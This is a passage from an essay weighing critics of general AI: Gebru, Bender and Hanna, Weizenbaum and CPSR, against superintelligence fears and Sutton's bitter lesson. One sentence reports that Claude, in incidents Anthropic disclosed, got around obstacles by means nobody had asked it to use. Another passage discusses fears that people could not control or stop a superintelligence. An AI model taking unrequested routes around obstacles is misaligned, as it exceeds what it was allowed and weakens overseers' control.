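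Gebru's main example is Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI that some doctors use to write up their conversations with patients. Older programs misheard words, she says, but Whisper makes up whole passages, including one about a man with a "terror knife". Some of its users don't keep the recording, so nobody can check the transcript. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of the recordings they tested.

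Whisper's invented text is alarming, but it doesn't quite fit Gebru's argument. Whisper has a fairly well-defined task, turning speech into text, sometimes in another language. It invents text because it generates likely sentences, as a chatbot does, so the fault comes more from the method than from the lack of a defined task. Koenecke's group could measure the fault because the task was clear, which does support Gebru.

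A hospital could also give a general model one job, test it on that job, and forbid the rest. The use would then be well scoped even though the model is not. This is the strongest practical reply to Gebru and Torres, and many organizations already work this way. But the model keeps all its other abilities. A program that only fills in forms can't break into a server, whereas in the incidents Anthropic reported in October 2026, Claude got around obstacles by means nobody had asked it to use. Tests on the intended job would reveal little about this kind of behavior.

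### Weizenbaum, quoted for something else

Bender and Hanna retell the story of ELIZA and contrast Weizenbaum with Minsky, who in 1956 had called human beings "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". But Weizenbaum objected even to machines that decide correctly, while most of Bender and Hanna's cases are about machines that got things wrong. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft someone else had committed, because software that searched 49 million photos had matched his driver's license to a frame from a surveillance video. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

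These are complaints about reliability, and a better program would resolve them. A case from 2020 is much closer to Weizenbaum's complaint about decisions made on grounds that nobody should accept. When the pandemic canceled Britain's A-level exams, an algorithm assigned grades based partly on how earlier students at the same school had done. Even if the grades were accurate on average, a student could object that the state had judged her by the results of strangers. The government withdrew the grades after protests and used teachers' assessments instead.

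### Small tools and who owns them

Gebru's alternative resembles the Lucas plan and UTOPIA, with language communities in place of trade unions. She models it on Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization in New Zealand that collects recordings to help revive the Māori language. It refused to license the recordings to an American company, because whatever it makes has to serve Māori people first. Gebru also works with Lesan, which builds tools for Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP. She wants such groups to share data among themselves and offer customers a single point of access.

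Like the UTOPIA researchers, the small firms have trouble reaching the market. After Meta announced a model that could translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, some potential investors told the firms to close. Customers asked them to come back when they covered more languages. Cost is less of an obstacle than one might think. DAIR calculated that a $400,000 computing cluster would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year, so it would pay for itself in about ten weeks, excluding electricity and staff. In *Data Rich*, the journalist Karen Hao (2026) similarly advises governments outside the United States and China to stop trying to compete in giant models and consider smaller, specialized systems.

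Gebru has an advantage over Noble because her alternatives already exist and people use them, but it is unclear whether they work better. Bender and Hanna say that machine translation does well on newspapers in a few dominant languages but can fail drastically on asylum claims in minority languages or dialects. If so, a local group with carefully chosen data could do better than a large company on those claims. Someone should compare the two on real asylum interviews, because investors are now deciding the question based on a press release.

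### Data, money and lineage

Weizenbaum feared programs too large for anyone to understand. Developers now also train image generators on collections too large for anyone to check every picture, as Bender and Hanna point out. The collections contain a great deal of pornography, including images of child abuse, and apps that "undress" a photograph of a classmate draw on what the models learned from it. The need for computing power also limits who can take part in research. Even leading universities have a fraction of what the big companies use, so the companies largely decide which questions researchers ask.

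Congress funded Strategic Computing, the DARPA program that CPSR opposed, which spent about $1 billion in ten years. Much of the money for AI now comes from companies and venture capitalists. Microsoft announced in January 2023 that it would put $10 billion into OpenAI alone, and in the second quarter of 2024 venture capitalists put $27.1 billion, nearly half of their investment, into AI and machine learning companies. According to press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that AGI would have arrived when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, calls the logic of that agreement straightforwardly commercial. In July 2026 Gebru told Scientific American that research incentives should be "decoupled from corporations or the military".

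Senators could question DARPA's director in public, and historians could later get the accounts under freedom of information law. The private investors who now fund AI are much less accountable to outsiders, so critics put more effort into reaching the public and the companies' own employees. Finn and DuPont see CPSR as a forerunner of today's protests by technology workers.

The most contentious addition to the old arguments is a charge about the ideological roots of the push for AGI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope to improve human beings through technology, expect machines to transform history, or give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace them through transhumanism to the eugenicists of the early 20th century, who wanted to control who had children.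 DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, adds that racist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

Gebru and Torres's evidence for their genealogy includes overlapping membership, a shared preoccupation with IQ, and the tens of billions of dollars that rich sympathizers have given. The genealogy may help to explain why AGI attracted so much money in the 2010s. It can't explain where the ambition came from, since McCarthy and Minsky already wanted machines with every feature of intelligence in 1955, and their reasons are on record. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. And the respectability of a goal's origins doesn't settle whether it is worth pursuing or dangerous. The argument about testing is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on the genealogy.

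### The fear that comes from Wiener

Other people want to limit AI because they expect it to succeed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

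Dreyfus would have thought such a ban unnecessary. CPSR feared machines too limited for the job, whereas the signatories fear machines that are better than people at achieving goals. They therefore repeat Wiener's worries that people may not be able to intervene in time and may have set the wrong goal. According to Bender and Hanna, McCarthy had wanted the new name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep Wiener out of the field.

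### Two reasons for one limit

Bender and Hanna dismiss this fear, calling estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, a fantasy that distracts from arrests like Williams's. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that Scott Aaronson had thought the two communities were more or less the same, then discovered that they "despise each other".

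People who think AGI is a myth and people who think it is near can both conclude that companies should build tools for defined tasks instead of pursuing AGI. The first group sees the race toward AGI as a waste that produces shoddy products and concentrates power. The second worries that people may be unable to control the resulting system.

The agreement does not extend to details. If researchers proved that they could control a superintelligence and the public approved, the October statement's conditions would be met, but Gebru would still object to who owned it and whose data went into it. A program that only found flaws in banks' software would be well scoped, but it would terrify the second villager. Face recognition also has a clear task, and the statement does not address it.

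Each side also has a reason to think the other does harm. Bender and Hanna believe that talk of doom advertises the product. CPSR's experience gives this some support, since its warnings about killer robots made Strategic Computing more credible to the Pentagon. Lucy Suchman, who has kept campaigning against autonomous weapons since her years in CPSR, made the point more broadly in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023). She argued that critics who debate whether "AI" is good or bad help to establish it as a single thing with powers of its own. She wants them to look at particular techniques, where people use them, and what effects they have. Similarly, Bender told GeekWire in 2025 that automation certainly has uses but that she doesn't think "AI is a thing". People who expect superintelligence can answer that treating every system separately makes it easy to miss what the systems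 have in common, including abilities that grow together as the models get larger.

### What the history teaches

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to the 1980s, when industry poured money into expert systems while most researchers neglected neural networks, which later proved far more useful. They call this a "goal lottery", in which luck and incentives determine which goals the field pursues, and conclude that it should pursue a variety of goals and approaches.

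Opponents of today's calls to abandon AGI draw a different lesson from the same events. They argue that expert systems were the well-scoped systems of their day, and that researchers had neglected general ways of learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the machine learning pioneer Richard Sutton wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". One of his examples is the speech recognition research that DARPA funded in the 1970s, which Weizenbaum had opposed. Programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that used less of this knowledge and more computation. On this view, the critics of 1965 to 1990 underrated progress, and forcing researchers to stick to defined tasks would have delayed the most useful tools.

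Sutton's lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a narrow system. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from data and does one job. Gebru could accept all of Sutton's claims about learning and still ask that a system be built for a stated task. General systems are better evidence against her. GPT-5.5 Pro, which solved Erdős's problem about distances between points, is a general-purpose model, and nobody has shown that a program built only for geometry would have found the answer.

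Nils Nilsson, who had protested against Lighthill's report, argued in a 2005 article against automating jobs one at a time with special-purpose programs. In the article, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, he called instead for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs. This is roughly what AI companies are now trying to sell.

Both sides can find some support in Terry Winograd's career. After he gave up on machines that understand language, he supervised Larry Page, a graduate student at Stanford. He, Page and two others wrote the paper on PageRank, a method that ranks web pages by the links that other pages make to them. PageRank relies on the judgment of the people who made the links instead of trying to understand the page, which is close to what Winograd had recommended in 1986. It made the search engine of Page's company, Google, the best of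 its time. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, while working on translation, a defined task with an accepted test.
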